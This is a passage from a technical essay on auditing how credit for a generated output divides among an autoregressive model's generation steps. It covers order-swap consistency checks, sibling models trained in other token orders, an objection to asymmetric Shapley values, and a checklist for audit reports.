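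For longer objects, the auditor can turn any order into any other by swapping neighbours, and the log-ratios of the swaps add up to the total difference between the orders. The auditor can't check every pair in every context, but can sample pairs at random from the saved partial objects to see whether large disagreements are common. This checks only the model's predictions, so Kim suggests also testing the decoding rule by using it to fill two positions in both orders and comparing what the model predicts next. The mathematics is sound, but the paper doesn't yet include broad tests on real models, so there is no established threshold for a worrying value of C.

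### When the model cannot run in another order

A left-to-right language model can't write its last sentence first, but we can still test process credit, because that test uses only the model's own order. We can also test object credit based on the as-is score, because an editor can type the same sentences in any order and rerun the calculation.

The problem arises when a client wants to know how the credit would have divided in another order. If the parts are few and common, the auditor can sort finished outputs, as for the Shapley values of the expected score. In the example, this predicts that B would get 0.72 and A 0.10 from a B-first generator that has the same output distribution and makes its choices according to it. The prediction assumes that the two orders agree on the distribution and doesn't test whether they do. The method is also impractical for whole texts. *Probability Consistency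 in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about recovering one order's predictions by sampling from a model trained on another.

The alternative is to train another model on the same data in a different order. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models in three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, in forward, backward or scrambled order. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. In theory, it should be the same in every order. The perplexities of forward and backward models were correlated above 0.99 across texts, but the forward models consistently did slightly better, and the gap widened with model size. Models trained on scrambled text did much worse than either.

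Sibling models can therefore disagree even under careful conditions, so the auditor should compare their outputs before comparing their credits. Training also needs care. According to Luo and colleagues, several earlier comparisons used different sequences because they left out the start-of-text marker or built a new tokenizer from reversed text. If neither sorting nor training is practical, the report should say that nobody has tested the effect of another order.

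### Links of zero strength

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that asymmetric Shapley values react to causal links that have no effect. Their example is a network with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, where all four input combinations are equally likely. When the inputs differ, each has a Shapley value of 1/4. If an analyst then assumes that the first input causes the second, but with a strength of zero, the data and the network stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second. Knowing only the first input leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the second input gets all the credit.

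This is a serious objection when the analyst has to guess the order, because a guess about a link that has no effect can decide which part gets the credit. But a generator's log records its order. Suppose a generator tosses a fair coin to decide on A and then another to decide on B, and the checker flags objects with exactly one part. In a run that produces B alone, the chance of a flag stays at 1/2 after the decision on A and rises to 1 after the decision on B. Credits of 0 for A and 1/2 for B correctly describe that run, and the stopping test would confirm them. If the second toss came to depend slightly on the first, B's credit would change slightly, without a jump. The jump in the original example occurs because the analyst switches from averaging over both orders to using only one. Heskes and colleagues themselves accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when causality follows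 from a clear temporal order.

The objection still applies in part to steps whose choices don't affect each other. In the coin example, a programmer could swap the two tosses without changing anything else, and the credits would swap too. A reader who sees 0 for the decision on A may conclude that it was irrelevant, although including A would have prevented the flag in this run. The auditor can detect such steps by changing the earlier choice and checking whether the model's probabilities for the later one stay the same. If they do, the report should give the pair's joint credit of 1/2 and explain that the split reflects only timing. The timing is still useful to a client who wants to halt bad runs early, because it shows that a check after the decision on A would achieve nothing.

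### What a report of step credit must state

- The audit question, and whether the target is process credit or object credit.
- The score, its scale, and what happens to missing parts.
- The list of parts or steps, including any that the model fixed together.
- The construction order, how the auditor established it, and the order weights.
- The model version and decoding rule, including the temperature, the number of positions per step, and whether the model selects a position before drawing its token.
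- The value of the finished object, the starting value, and the sum of the credits.
- The number of rollouts and the standard error of each credit.
- The result of the stopping test or the rebuilding test, including any failures.
- For any comparison between orders, whether the outputs agree and how large a difference the test could have missed.
- Any steps whose choices ignore each other, and any large interactions between parts.
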